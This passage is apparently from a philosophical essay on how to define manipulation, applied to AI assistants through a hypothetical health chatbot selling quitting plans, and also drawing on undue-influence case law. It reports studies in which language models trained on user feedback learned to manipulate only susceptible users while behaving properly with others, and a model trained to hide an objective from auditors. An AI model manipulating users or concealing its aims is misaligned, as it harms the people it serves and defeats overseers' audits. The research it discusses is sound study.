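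Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be to do so. Gorin's example of a politician illustrates the appeal of this definition. She gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win the election, and she would switch to anything that worked better. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaces "careless" with "indifferent", since many manipulators plan with great care, and describes the influence by its function instead of anyone's intention. YouTube's "watch next" system then counts as manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and showing viewers a reason to watch plays no part in explaining which videos it chooses.

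Klenk's definition is broad. He accepts that it counts many sales as manipulative, because sellers seldom care whether their methods reveal reasons to buy, along with many of the ways parents steer small children. He replies that manipulation is not bad in itself. The definition may also be too narrow. Klenk counts Mike as a careless influencer, but Mike may sincerely believe that his fear is a reason for Janice to stay at home and want her to see that reason, in which case the definition would not count him as manipulative.

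### Definitions written for AI

Applied to a language model, most of these definitions require somebody to say what the model intends. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper, tried to avoid this. On their definition, a system's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and the response has at least one of these causes:

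- the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost for refusing.

"Benefit" here means a better score on the system's training objective, such as a higher reward. The company's profits count only if training rewards them. Recommending the useless tea earns the company no money, but it would still benefit the assistant if training rewarded grateful replies. The condition separates manipulation from error, which a developer has to fix in other ways.

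The definition covers a case that particularly worries AI researchers, in which a system learns to sway the people who score its answers. It also covers frightening pictures of diseased lungs, jokes that briefly mislead the listener, and novels with a twist. Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition may be too broad. As safety researchers, they would rather know about every such behaviour, including the beneficial ones, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong.

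El-Sayed and colleagues apply their distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation to outputs rather than systems. They count a convincing output as manipulative only if it exploits a bias or misrepresents a fact and is also likely to degrade people's decision-making. Their discussion begins from the hidden-influence account, but their final wording mentions neither secrecy nor intention, which makes the definition easier to apply when only a transcript is available. The definition probably leaves out some open pressure, though. A companion app that threatens to stop talking to a lonely user unless he subscribes may be telling the truth and exploiting no bias, since he really would lose a kind of friend. Kenton and colleagues' clause about pressure covers this case.

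Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on a single definition. They describe four things that a definition might include:

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward, or reduces the loss, that it receives in training.
- **Intent.** A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about whether it has a mind.
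- **Covertness.** An influence is covert to the degree that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm.** On the account they take from recent work, an action harms a person if the person would have been better off on balance without it.

Each of these could be missing from a case that people would want to call manipulation. Even an incentive isn't necessary, because an untrained system with random settings could, by a very unlikely chance, produce highly skilled manipulation. Covertness is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed what a system was doing to them, but people may be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

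### Reading an incentive or an intention off a system

Incentives are the easiest of the four to study without value judgements. Researchers draw the training set-up as a causal influence diagram. Its boxes stand for the system's decisions, the parts of the world they affect and the training reward, and its arrows show what affects what. The system has an incentive to control some part of the world if a path of arrows runs from its decisions, through that part, to the reward.

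Suppose training rewards the health assistant for every quitting plan it sells. A path runs from the message to the father's fear, then to the purchase and the reward, so the assistant has an incentive to frighten him. Now suppose training rewards it only for the marks that doctors give its written answers, which no smoker reads. The path to the reward now runs through the doctors' opinions rather than a smoker's fear, so the assistant may learn to impress doctors.

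The incentive to change users' preferences also depends on how long a period the training reward covers. A recommender system can't get anyone addicted with one video, but a system rewarded for total viewing over a year has an incentive to change what its users will want next month.

Carroll and colleagues point out several limits. Somebody has to choose which variables go in the diagram, and it is not obvious where a person's beliefs stop and their preferences start. The diagram shows which behaviour would be rewarded, but a system may never discover that behaviour. Relying on the training objective alone, as Kenton and colleagues do, can also mislead. A model that has learned to predict text from the internet may guilt-trip people because people online do, even though no reward ever depended on how a reader felt.

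Intent is meant to pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. On one proposal that Carroll and colleagues review, a system intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects the action to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative. To check this directly, researchers need to know the system's expectations and goals, but a language model does not store either in a readable form. Carroll and colleagues suggest that researchers instead change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts.

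In the smoker's case, a researcher could build a simulation in which frightened fathers buy less and reassured fathers buy more. If the assistant learns this and switches from mentioning the daughter to reassuring the father, it was probably choosing its words for their effect on sales. To test for carelessness in Klenk's sense, the researcher could keep the messages' effect on sales the same but send the assistant customers whom the plan cannot help. If it sells to them just as hard, its choice of message doesn't depend on whether they have a reason to buy. Klenk proposes comparisons of this kind but considers the details unfinished.

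Later experiments have made some of this less hypothetical. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned manipulative tactics, and even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, they learned to identify those users and behave properly with the rest. This is hard to explain as imitation or chance, because the behaviour varied with what each kind of user rewarded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could converse with the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, and an outside regulator may well have the same limited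 access.

These methods can show what a system's behaviour is tuned to achieve, but several of the definitions depend on whether a father's fear was excessive, which the methods can't show.

### The three messages under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the smoker's three messages. It leaves out Carroll and colleagues, who do not combine their four concepts into a verdict.

| Definition | Plain message | Paid plan | Useless tea |
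|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, he can see its purpose | Only if it hides the company's stake or why it chose that moment | Only if the assistant knows the tea is useless |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle, 1996) | No, unless it aims at too much fear | The same, unless it also oversells the plan | Yes, if the assistant is trying to give him false hope |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Borderline | Borderline, and worse at two in the morning | Yes, if the assistant misleads him on purpose |
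| Careless of reasons (Klenk) | Depends on why the assistant chose the sentence | Yes, if it chose whatever sells | No, if it was sincerely trying to inform him |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if fear bypassed his judgement and his quitting earns reward | Yes, if fear bypassed his judgement and the sale earns reward | Yes, if he believes in the tea and his response earns reward |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | No, unless the fear exploits a bias and degrades his decision | The same, unless it also misrepresents the plan | Yes, it misrepresents the facts about his health |

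In the tea example, the classification depends heavily on whether a definition requires a guilty mind. An assistant that honestly believes the tea works is not manipulating under most of the definitions, but it is under El-Sayed and colleagues'. A developer who wants to protect smokers may prefer theirs for that reason.

The paid plan is a better test of aim-neutrality. A definition based only on the text has to treat the sentence about the daughter the same way in both messages. The definitions from Klenk and from Kenton and colleagues can distinguish the messages because they also depend on how the assistant came to send them, and applying them doesn't require disapproving of profit. If training rewarded the assistant for getting people to quit by any means that worked, the plain message would be the manipulative one on Klenk's definition.

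Most of the conditions in the table are questions of fact, however difficult. "Too much fear" and "degrades his decision" are not.

### Which words need a standard

Standards of good reasoning concern whether a person's beliefs fit the evidence and whether their choices serve their own aims, while moral standards concern what people owe one another. An honest adviser may reason worse than a swindler, so people who disagree about ethics may still agree that somebody has misjudged a risk.

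Sunstein's definition needs the word "sufficiently", because without it the definition would cover a friend's cheerful tone of voice. He deliberately leaves open how much reflection is sufficient, since buying chewing gum requires less than taking out a mortgage. The word could be defined by a standard of good reasoning, for instance that a person has reflected enough when further thought would be unlikely to change the choice. Sunstein's own explanations use more moral terms. He says that the problem arises when people "justly complain" that they have not had a fair chance to decide for themselves. This wording supports Klenk's criticism that Sunstein relies on an unstated theory of which influence is appropriate.

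Sunstein's later work has moved further in this direction. His book *Manipulation* recommends defining manipulation before judging it, yet he expects his preferred definitions to "embed something like an account" of why it is presumptively wrong. *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (Sunstein, 2016) separates what manipulation is from what is wrong with it, but maintains that neither can be understood without considering dignity. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he defines manipulation as trickery that does not respect people as capable of reflective choice. A rater who uses that definition has to decide whether a message was disrespectful, which looks like a moral judgement.

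Noggle's definition contains no moral words, but raters would need a moral view to apply it to a guilt trip, because the standard for "faulty" changes with the state of mind. A belief is faulty if it is false, and a doctor can settle whether the tea works. Calling fear faulty requires a judgement about how bad the danger is, though hardly a moral one. Guilt, however, is fitting only if a person has done something wrong, so nobody can tell whether Mike gave Janice a faulty emotion without deciding what a grown daughter owes her parents. The same applies to the smoker if the sentence about his daughter makes him feel guilty as well as afraid.

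They could avoid this by asking only whether the influencer regards the guilt as undeserved. But then Mike would not count as manipulative, because he is too self-righteous to see the guilt as undeserved, and it is unclear how the test would apply to a chatbot.

**Harm** can be defined without moral terms as being worse off, since a person can be worse off without anyone having wronged them. But this definition needs a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues reject the simplest one, the person's state before the influence, because it would count every change as harm, including learning something from the news. A more promising baseline is how the person would have changed without the system. Compared with hearing nothing, the smoker may be better off with the paid plan. Compared with using an assistant that would have given him the number of a free helpline, he is probably worse off.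 Which comparison is fair depends on what the company owed him, so choosing a baseline can reintroduce a moral question. A researcher could fix the baseline in advance and count only years of life, but that would leave out other effects, such as the weeks he spends lying awake.

"Exploit" can mean simply "use", as with a coal seam, or "take unfair advantage of", as with a worker. El-Sayed and colleagues use it in the moral sense in their list of kinds of influence, where exploitation means "unjustly taking advantage of an individual's circumstances". In their definition of manipulation, which refers to exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, it can just mean "use". The definition must then rely more on its condition about degraded decisions to distinguish manipulation from other influence, because mental shortcuts often serve people well, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. Calling a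 decision degraded requires a standard of good reasoning, though not obviously a moral one.

Susser and colleagues also depend on the word "exploit". They judge a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, partly by whether it exploits people's weaknesses or corrects them. A nutrition label corrects them, while placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly exploits them, even if the diners end up healthier. They add that the placement might still be justified, so "exploit" can't simply mean "wrongly use". But calling something a weakness requires an idea of what it is to decide well.

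A writer who tries to avoid moral terms may still need one. Zardiashvili (2024) attempts a purely analytic account in *Power and dignity*, a legal thesis on online advertising. The account distinguishes forms of influence by whether they change a person's options or the person's perception of them, and by whether an acceptable choice remains. Zardiashvili concedes in a footnote that what is acceptable depends on one's moral standpoint, since Plato thought death more acceptable than the loss of freedom.

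### The price of a value-free definition

Only parts of these definitions are value-free: Carroll and colleagues' notion of an incentive, Kenton and colleagues' condition that the person's response benefits the system, and covertness, if it means only that the person was unaware of the influence. None of these is enough by itself to define manipulation. Nearly every assistant that learns from its users' approval has an incentive to affect them, including a good one. Defining manipulation as influence the person is unaware of would include a nurse helping a patient under anaesthetic, and would exclude the cases of Adams and the nagging teenager.

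Klenk's definition comes closer to avoiding moral terms. The word "reason" is evaluative, since a reason is something that counts in favour of a choice. But if training rewards a system only for viewing time, we can tell that the system is indifferent to viewers' reasons without deciding what those reasons are. This is no longer possible once the developer also rewards helpfulness, as developers of assistants generally do, because somebody then has to judge whether the answers that raters score as helpful are the ones that reveal good reasons. Even when indifference is easy to establish, the definition covers a large part of ordinary commerce.

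More of the definitions can avoid moral terms. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition does if "exploiting" means "using", but it then leaves out some open pressure. Kenton and colleagues' definition avoids them for false beliefs and fear, but it then includes health warnings and comedy. Noggle's 1996 version also avoids them within the same limits, but it leaves out nagging. Guilt and shame are among the most common tools of manipulators, and any definition that depends on whether those feelings are deserved needs a moral standard. Susser and colleagues' definition can also avoid moral terms if a theory of good decision-making identifies the weaknesses, but it leaves out whatever the manipulator does openly. Sunstein's can avoid them only if "sufficiently" has a narrower meaning than he gives it.

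Connolly would say that the missed cases are the ones people care about, and he would be right about guilt trips. Oppenheim could answer that a research term doesn't have to cover everything the ordinary word does, as long as nobody later confuses the two. A company could follow his advice by leaving out the word "manipulation". It could report that training rewarded its assistant for sales, that the sales depended on making fathers afraid, and that the assistant kept selling even when the plan could not help the customer. People who disagree about what manipulation is could check each of those statements and might learn more from them than from the label.

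## The view that one word covers several different concepts

Disputes over manipulation may come from the way language works rather than from a clash of values. Many ordinary words apply on the basis of several features, without fixing how much each one counts. People can argue over such words indefinitely, even when nobody is praising or blaming anything.

### Two painful days

Gallie suspected that only evaluative concepts are at once complex, open to rival weightings and liable to change unpredictably. If he was right, the long dispute over manipulation is evidence that the word is evaluative. Väyrynen offers "painful" as a counterexample to Gallie's claim.

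Suppose someone has a dull ache, rated 3 out of 10, for eight hours on Monday, and a few short bursts of severe pain, rated 9 and lasting half an hour in total, on Tuesday. Which day was more painful depends on how much intensity counts against duration. If we multiply intensity by hours, Monday was worse, by 24 to 4.5. If we compare only the worst moments, Tuesday was worse. Rules between these two also give different results. Squaring the intensity before multiplying still makes Monday worse, by 72 to 40.5, but cubing it makes Tuesday worse, by 364.5 to 216. The meaning of "painful" doesn't determine which rule to use, so two people who know everything about both days could still disagree about which was more painful.

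So "painful" has all the features that Gallie thought only evaluative concepts have. It combines at least two things, severity and length. People can weigh these differently and still make sense, and new circumstances may change the weighting unpredictably. Its exemplars are pains that are both severe and long, and people can argue about which of the two days resembles them more.

But Väyrynen denies that "painful" is evaluative in meaning. He separates what a word means from what speakers do with it. A British estate agent who mentions south-facing windows is recommending the house, but a painter who wants no direct sun in the studio understands the phrase without hearing a recommendation. Similarly, someone who denies that being painful makes an experience bad may be wrong about pain without misunderstanding the word. If Väyrynen is right, a word can provoke lasting disputes without being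 evaluative.

An obvious objection is that "painful" is evaluative. The standard scientific definition calls pain an unpleasant experience, and some philosophers think that feeling a pain is partly evaluating something. Väyrynen replies that a theory of what pain is need not be a theory of what "painful" means. His other examples are less open to this objection. Economics textbooks define money by three functions (medium of exchange, unit of account and store of value), and something can serve one of these without serving another. Hardly anyone would call "same species" a term of praise, and biologists don't apply it by interbreeding alone. They count coyotes and wolves as different species although the two can interbreed, and they also group organisms that reproduce asexually into species.

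A subtler objection is that people bother to argue about pain only because something they value depends on it. When a hospital runs short of painkillers, its staff may have to decide whether brief, intense attacks are more painful than a slightly milder pain that never stops. A doctor might favour the patient with constant pain because it does more damage to a person's life. Väyrynen accepts that values can influence how people weigh intensity against duration, but he thinks this doesn't have to make those values part of the word's meaning. He also thinks values may make a dispute worth having even if the dispute would be possible without them.

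This reply is compatible with much of the moral-judgement view. A person's values may well explain why they mind pressure more than secrecy, and so why they call the message to the smoker manipulative. Väyrynen needs to deny only that the word itself expresses those values.

### Other reasons to think the word evaluates

On this argument, the long disagreement over the word "manipulative" is not evidence that the word is evaluative. It may still be evaluative for other reasons, most obviously that people use it to complain.

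Fleur Jongepier and Klenk review the case for and against treating manipulation as wrong by definition. Several features that people associate with manipulation, such as deceiving others or using them for one's own benefit, already seem objectionable. On the other hand, Allen Wood describes a politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of calling security, and the audience might well applaud. Wood also points out that people say "it manipulates its users" to explain what is wrong with a social media platform. The explanation would lose some of its force if the word simply meant a wrong kind of influence.

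Wood's point about explanation is not decisive. "It was cruel" also explains what was wrong with an act, by indicating what sort of wrong it was. But Väyrynen has argued elsewhere that not even "cruel" is evaluative in meaning. He could treat the criticism in "manipulative" like the estate agent's recommendation, as something listeners infer because they know people generally dislike this kind of influence.

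### How disputes about words end

Some disputes about words are negotiations over what standard to use. If one cook calls a curry spicy and another says it isn't spicy at all, there may be no settled standard that makes either of them right. The second cook may want more chilli, perhaps because they have entered a contest for fiery dishes. Once the cooks agree on what the curry is for, they can agree on how hot it must be to count as spicy.

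Väyrynen thinks how hard it is to reach agreement depends on the stakes, whether or not the word is evaluative. Colleagues may argue stubbornly over whether their shared office is cold if one fears falling ill and the other fears sweating through a shirt before a date. People with different theories of distributive justice can drop the subject if they would judge every policy under discussion the same way.

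People can agree on a bad standard. If delegates at a development conference decide that anyone with a thousand dollars to spare is rich, outsiders can point to facts that make this absurd. Likewise, if a company and its testing contractor agree that only false statements count as manipulation, smokers whom the company's AI assistant frightened into buying a plan could reasonably object.

Negotiation also suits some disputes better than others. Väyrynen distinguishes four types, and a quarrel about manipulation could involve any of them:

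- **What the word should count in a particular setting.** Raters may disagree about whether two reminders a day amount to pressure for the purposes of their study. They can usually settle this among themselves.
- **What the word means, or ought to mean, in general.** People may disagree about whether "manipulation" should cover influence that nobody intended.
- **What the thing itself is.** Philosophers may disagree about whether manipulation just is influence that is indifferent to reasons.
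- **What makes particular cases count.** Two people may agree that the sales message manipulated the smoker but disagree about whether the fear or the hidden profit made it manipulative.

All four can look like an endless contest. Väyrynen therefore doubts that essential contestability is a single phenomenon, or that the label explains much about why people disagree.

### A cloud of definitions

In *A theory of manipulative speech*, Justin D'Ambrosio (2026) defines such speech as covertly strategic. The definition builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers are supposed to cooperate and be open about what they are doing. On this definition, a manipulative speaker pursues their own goals at the listener's expense while taking steps to appear cooperative. When D'Ambrosio presented the idea, people objected that manipulation need not be intentional, or need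 not be deceptive, and some called the definition "ridiculous".

Changing D'Ambrosio's definition of manipulation to satisfy one critic would have provoked another. In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, he concludes that he and his critics had each defined a slightly different concept, and that all of these concepts were legitimate. He estimates that philosophers have produced about twenty definitions of manipulation, and holds that they agree on a wide range of ordinary cases and disagree only about borderline ones. For example, two definitions that differ only in whether manipulation must be intentional will both cover the same deliberate manipulators. They will differ only on cases such as a recommender system that steers people although nobody meant it to.

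English usage doesn't determine which of these definitions is correct, because people rarely need to tell them apart in ordinary life. The word therefore has what D'Ambrosio calls a cloud of admissible meanings, and a counterexample to one definition shows only that the person offering it has a different one in mind. People choose a definition for a purpose, and others should judge the choice by how well it serves that purpose.

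D'Ambrosio distinguishes this from ordinary vagueness. With "tall", people hesitate over how much height is enough, but the definitions of manipulation differ over whether a feature such as intention is needed at all. It also differs from the familiar ambiguity that Cohen illustrates with an orthopaedist who manipulates a fracture, since no linguist would say the word has twenty separate senses. It most resembles what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. However carefully people define a word, they will eventually meet a strange case that the definition doesn't settle, and they will have to decide what to say about it. For instance, a definition of "see" may not settle whether someone who hallucinates a tiger sees a tiger. D'Ambrosio studied how English speakers use "see", with samples of more than 300, and found significant disagreement.

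D'Ambrosio sees no grounds for saying that "manipulation" refers to one property in particular before people start to debate unusual cases. Clear cases could perhaps fix the word's meaning, as samples of gold fix the meaning of "gold", so that manipulation is whatever Iago was doing to Othello. But Iago's conduct was deliberate, secret and harmful, so the example doesn't settle which of these properties the word refers to.

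If D'Ambrosio is right, people who disagree about what makes Iago a manipulator are choosing between neighbouring concepts that all include him, and their choice affects only borderline cases. In that case, the dispute is not about the core of the concept, and manipulation fails Waldron's test.

However, the definitions agree less than D'Ambrosio suggests. The everyday tactics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists include nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard to fit into definitions based on hidden influence. D'Ambrosio's requirement of covertness seems to exclude a case as ordinary as a teenager openly nagging for a phone.

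Marcia Baron has suggested that manipulation is "too varied" to have core cases. Jongepier and Klenk take a middle position: they hold that there are core cases, such as Iago's manipulation of Othello, but don't insist that these all share a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. They borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists can study without agreeing on where a hill becomes one. This seems right about Iago, but it doesn't settle which other cases people agree on. If those cases don't include nagging and guilt trips, many disputes about manipulation are about central cases, and Waldron's test is easier to pass. Väyrynen's account allows for such disputes, since people who weigh the same features differently can disagree about central cases too.

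### Four measures in place of one label

To test whether one word covers several concepts, the philosopher David Chalmers recommends in *Verbal Disputes* that people try doing without it. He begins with William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Distinguishing these two meanings resolves the dispute over whether he goes round the squirrel.

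Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state a disagreement. If they can't, their dispute was probably verbal. He makes an exception for very basic terms such as "good", which may have no substitutes. For disputes over what something is, he also suggests replacing the word with numbered versions. "Manipulation-1" could mean hidden influence, and "manipulation-2" could mean influence that leads someone into a mistake. One could then ask whether anybody disagrees about either.

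The corresponding proposal for AI is to drop the label from test results and report hiddenness, falsity, pressure and harm separately. The table does this for the three messages to the smoker. Its entries depend on the assumptions that the assistant believes the tea works, that the sales message doesn't reveal who owns the programme, and that harm is measured against the smoker hearing nothing.

| Measure | Plain message | Paid plan | Useless tea |
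|---|---|---|---|
| Hiddenness | Low | High, because he doesn't know the company profits | Low |
| Falsity | None | None | A false claim about a remedy |
| Pressure | A fear for his daughter | The same | The same |
| Harm | Unlikely | Depends on the price and whether the plan works | Likely, if he relies on the tea and keeps smoking |

Readers who object mainly to hidden interests can look at the first row, and those who object mainly to harm can look at the last. The measures may also deserve different moral verdicts. Jongepier and Klenk point out that if no single element is common to all manipulation, there can't be one moral reason against all of it. They suggest that sulking to get one's way might always be bad while comforting a friend is fine, though both are arguably manipulative.

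Reporting four separate measures would also expose false agreement. D'Ambrosio observes that people readily agree that we must "save democracy" without meaning the same thing by it. Similarly, two AI companies could both promise never to build a manipulative model, one meaning that the model won't lie and the other that it won't play on people's fears.

The new terms bring their own difficulties, since harm has to be measured against a baseline and people may disagree about how much pressure a true sentence can exert. Some people will also still disagree after giving up the word. One may think it wrong to frighten a father in order to sell him something, even something useful, and another may see nothing wrong with it. By Chalmers's test, their dispute was never merely verbal, but giving up the word has at least helped them see what they were arguing about.

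### The choice of purpose

A defender of the moral-judgement view can reply that choosing a purpose is itself a value choice. Queloz's *The Ethics of Conceptualization* collects several similar remarks, including the philosopher Charles Stevenson's "to choose a definition is to plead a cause". The four measures also reflect a choice, since they leave out whether the assistant exploited a weakness peculiar to this man and whether it treated him with respect, which some theorists consider central. A company whose assistant is truthful but relentless would readily publish its score for falsity and might never measure pressure.

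D'Ambrosio can accept most of this, since he says definitions are better or worse given people's interests. But people with different interests will then choose different definitions, and the dispute over values becomes a dispute over purposes. This is still some progress, because people who have to state a purpose can't present their definition as simply what the word means.

Somebody also has to combine the measures. A hospital that knows the intensity and duration of two patients' pain still has to decide who gets the last dose of painkiller. Similarly, a laboratory may find that one version of its assistant tells fewer falsehoods and another applies less pressure. Choosing which version to release involves weighing falsehoods against pressure, whether or not the laboratory calls the total "manipulation".

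Another reply is that lawmakers and journalists will keep using the single word. Chalmers grants that some verbal disputes matter for this reason. A philosopher might resolve a dispute over "torture" by distinguishing senses, but whether the community calls an act torture may gravely affect its attitude to that act. What counts as "murder" or "marriage" can change people's lives. Similarly, a court applying a ban on manipulation has to give a verdict rather than four scores, and a journalist will probably turn the scores into one headline. This is a good reason to keep arguing about the public meaning of the word, but a much weaker reason for researchers to report one number when they could report four.

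### Choosing a definition by need

If definitions serve purposes, some may serve them better than others. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks why anyone should let a redefined concept guide what they think and do. He argues that greater precision is not always a good enough reason. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, someone asks for a knife to cut bread and gets a razor blade because it is sharper. He also considers attempts to sharpen the vague concept of a person to settle debates about abortion. If the sharpened concept turned out to permit infanticide, people might well conclude that they should give up the added precision.

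A new definition also doesn't change what people care about. Ronald Dworkin proposed to define liberty so that it could never conflict with equality. Bernard Williams objected that people want liberty largely because they don't want to be in someone else's power, and they will still want this whatever the word means. Queloz agrees with Williams and thinks Dworkin's definition would keep people from noticing a real conflict. A company that defined manipulation as making false statements would face the same objection. Its users would still resent an assistant that used true statements to frighten them into buying things, but the company's tests would not count this as manipulation.

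Queloz proposes judging concepts by whether people need them, which depends on people's concerns, limited capacities and circumstances. The smoker, reading his phone at two in the morning, doesn't want to buy something he will regret, and he can't investigate the company. He needs a rough warning that makes him stop and think. "Manipulative" may serve him better than four scores would, and Queloz argues that vague concepts are sometimes just what people need. An auditor with a month, ten thousand transcripts and the sales records has more use for the separate scores.

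This approach lets people reject some definitions without first settling what manipulation is. Queloz contrasts definitions that deserve authority with "conceptual gerrymandering". His example is an authoritarian government that promotes a concept of legitimacy whose criteria it is certain to meet. If a company chose its definition of manipulation because its own model would pass, it would be doing much the same, and the definition would be of little use to anyone who wanted protection from the model.

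People with different concerns may still need different concepts. Queloz describes two ways of thinking about liberty, as freedom from interference and as not being at anyone's mercy. A company that harvests personal data without interfering in anyone's life threatens only the second kind of liberty. Similarly, one smoker may want an assistant that scares him into quitting, while another may want only the facts. They have good reason to prefer different definitions of manipulation, but the company whose assistant they both use still has to decide which one to build into it.

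## The view that a value-based standard can be applied consistently, as courts do with undue influence

A company that must build one standard into an assistant for users with different values is in much the same position as a judge. English judges have ruled on undue influence since at least 1764, and they are open about the values involved. In the House of Lords case *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), Lord Nicholls explained that influence is undue whenever the consent it produces "ought not fairly to be treated" as an expression of free will. He thought a more precise definition was impossible because people gain and use influence over one another in too many ways.

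"Fairly" is plainly evaluative, but a standard that rests on values could still give predictable verdicts if judges follow the same steps, publish their reasons and answer to a higher court. Under those constraints, the verdict might depend little on which judge hears the case or whether that judge dislikes the outcome. The law of undue influence is the best evidence that this is possible.

### How a claim works

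A court that finds undue influence can cancel a gift or contract, and the claimant usually gets the property back. There are two ways to prove it. In cases of actual undue influence, the claimant has direct evidence of what the other person did, such as relentless bullying. In cases of presumed undue influence, the claimant relies on an inference from the circumstances. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, stressed in 2022 that these are two ways of proving the same thing. Its summary of the law, which Hill (2024), in *Undue Influence (Collatory Case)*, reproduces, describes the second route roughly as follows:

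1. The claimant shows that the other person had influence over them, for example because they trusted that person to look after their affairs. With some relationships, including doctor and patient, lawyer and client, and spiritual adviser and follower, courts take the influence for granted and allow no argument about it.
2. The claimant shows that the transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives do not readily account for it.
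3. The burden of proof then shifts. The other person has to show that the claimant made a free and independent decision.
4. The usual way to show this is to prove that the claimant had competent, fully informed advice from someone independent. Advice is neither essential nor always enough, since a person can understand a gift perfectly and still be under someone's influence when they make it.

Most of the value judgement is in the second step. Lord Nicholls thought that people would rightly ridicule the law without this step, because a court would have to be suspicious of every Christmas present from a child to a parent. To say which motives are ordinary, a judge needs some idea of how people normally treat one another, and probably of how they should. But this question is much narrower than whether the influence was improper, and witnesses can give direct evidence on it, such as how large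 the gift was, what the giver had left and how long the two people had known each other.

### The sister who wanted her money back

The leading case is Allcard v Skinner (1887), and the facts here come from Allen's *Allcard v Skinner* (2022). In 1868 a priest introduced Miss Allcard, then 26, to an Anglican sisterhood that worked among the London poor. She joined formally in 1870, under a vow of poverty and a rule of obedience, and could not seek outside advice without the consent of the superior, Miss Skinner. From 1871 Miss Allcard gave Miss Skinner money and railway stock she had inherited from her father. She left in 1879, and in 1885 she sued for £10,171, well over a million pounds in today's money.

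The trial judge dismissed the claim because Miss Allcard had known the sisterhood's rules when she chose to join and had talked to her brother, who was a barrister. The Court of Appeal, which considered only two gifts of railway stock, thought the judge should have looked at her condition when she made the gifts, by which time she was living under the rule of obedience. The judges found that Miss Skinner had put no pressure on her and had kept nothing for herself, since the money went to charity. *Equitable Undue Influence and Religion* (Ridge, 2024) explains that they would still have found for Miss Allcard, but she lost because she had waited too long to sue.

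Two courts therefore disagreed about undue influence on much the same facts, which weakens the case for judge-neutrality. However, their judgments show that they disagreed about the moment at which to examine the giver's freedom. The higher court settled the point, and later judges could follow it. By contrast, if two raters classify the same chatbot message differently, nobody may ever learn why.

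### Seven wives and their banks

In Etridge, the House of Lords heard eight appeals together. In seven of them, a wife had mortgaged her interest in the family home to secure her husband's business debts and later said that he had improperly influenced her. In the eighth, a wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her. The banks had not pressured anyone, and they could not know what husbands said to their wives at home.

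The judges held that such a guarantee does not ordinarily call for an explanation, since a couple's fortunes usually rise and fall together and a wife may have good reasons to help. But they thought the risk of abuse high enough to require precautions every time a wife guarantees her husband's debts, or a husband his wife's. The bank must take reasonable steps to see that she understands what she is agreeing to. It can explain the risks at a private meeting, or ordinarily rely on her solicitor's confirmation that she has had proper advice. Four of the seven wives won their appeals, although Mrs Harris's victory was only preliminary. Mrs Etridge and two others lost, and so did the wife who had sued her solicitor.

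This is a useful model for anyone who has to apply a contested standard on a large scale. The judges made the value judgement themselves and gave banks a procedure that a clerk can follow without making another one. But a solicitor's letter shows only that the wife received an explanation, not that she was free to refuse. Lord Nicholls admitted that the precautions would not stop every abuse, and the wives' lawyers called the system of advice a charade. Similarly, an AI company could easily end up with a procedure that everyone applies in the same way but that detects only some of the influence it was meant to prevent.

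The procedure has not ended the litigation either. McMeel (2025), in *UKSC on undue influence*, reports that in June 2025 the UK Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeal over a loan that was formally joint but partly paid off one partner's debts. The Supreme Court accepted that undue influence still has a role in such cases. These cases illustrate Gallie's openness condition well, because couples and lenders keep inventing arrangements that earlier judges had not considered.

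### California's four factors

American states have their own versions of the doctrine. Quinn, Goldman and colleagues (2010), in *Undue Influence*, studied the problem for the San Francisco courts because California's Probate Code used the term without defining it. The state has since adopted a definition, the California Welfare and Institutions Code's *§ 15610.70* (2013), on which undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court has to consider four factors:

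- **The victim's vulnerability.** Illness, isolation, emotional distress and dependence all count, and so does whether the influencer knew or should have known about them.
- **The influencer's apparent authority.** The influencer may be, for instance, a relative, a carer, a lawyer, a spiritual adviser or an expert.
- **The influencer's tactics.** Examples are controlling someone's medication or contact with others, using affection or intimidation, and making changes in haste, in secret or at inappropriate times.
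- **The fairness of the result.** The court can look at what the victim lost, what they received in return and whether the change fits their earlier intentions.

Under the statute, an unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence. The statute doesn't otherwise specify how to weigh the four factors, so two judges could agree on each one and still reach different verdicts. But the list does make it harder for a judge to ignore inconvenient facts. Under the third factor, for example, a judge would have to consider that the smoker bought his quitting plan at two in the morning.

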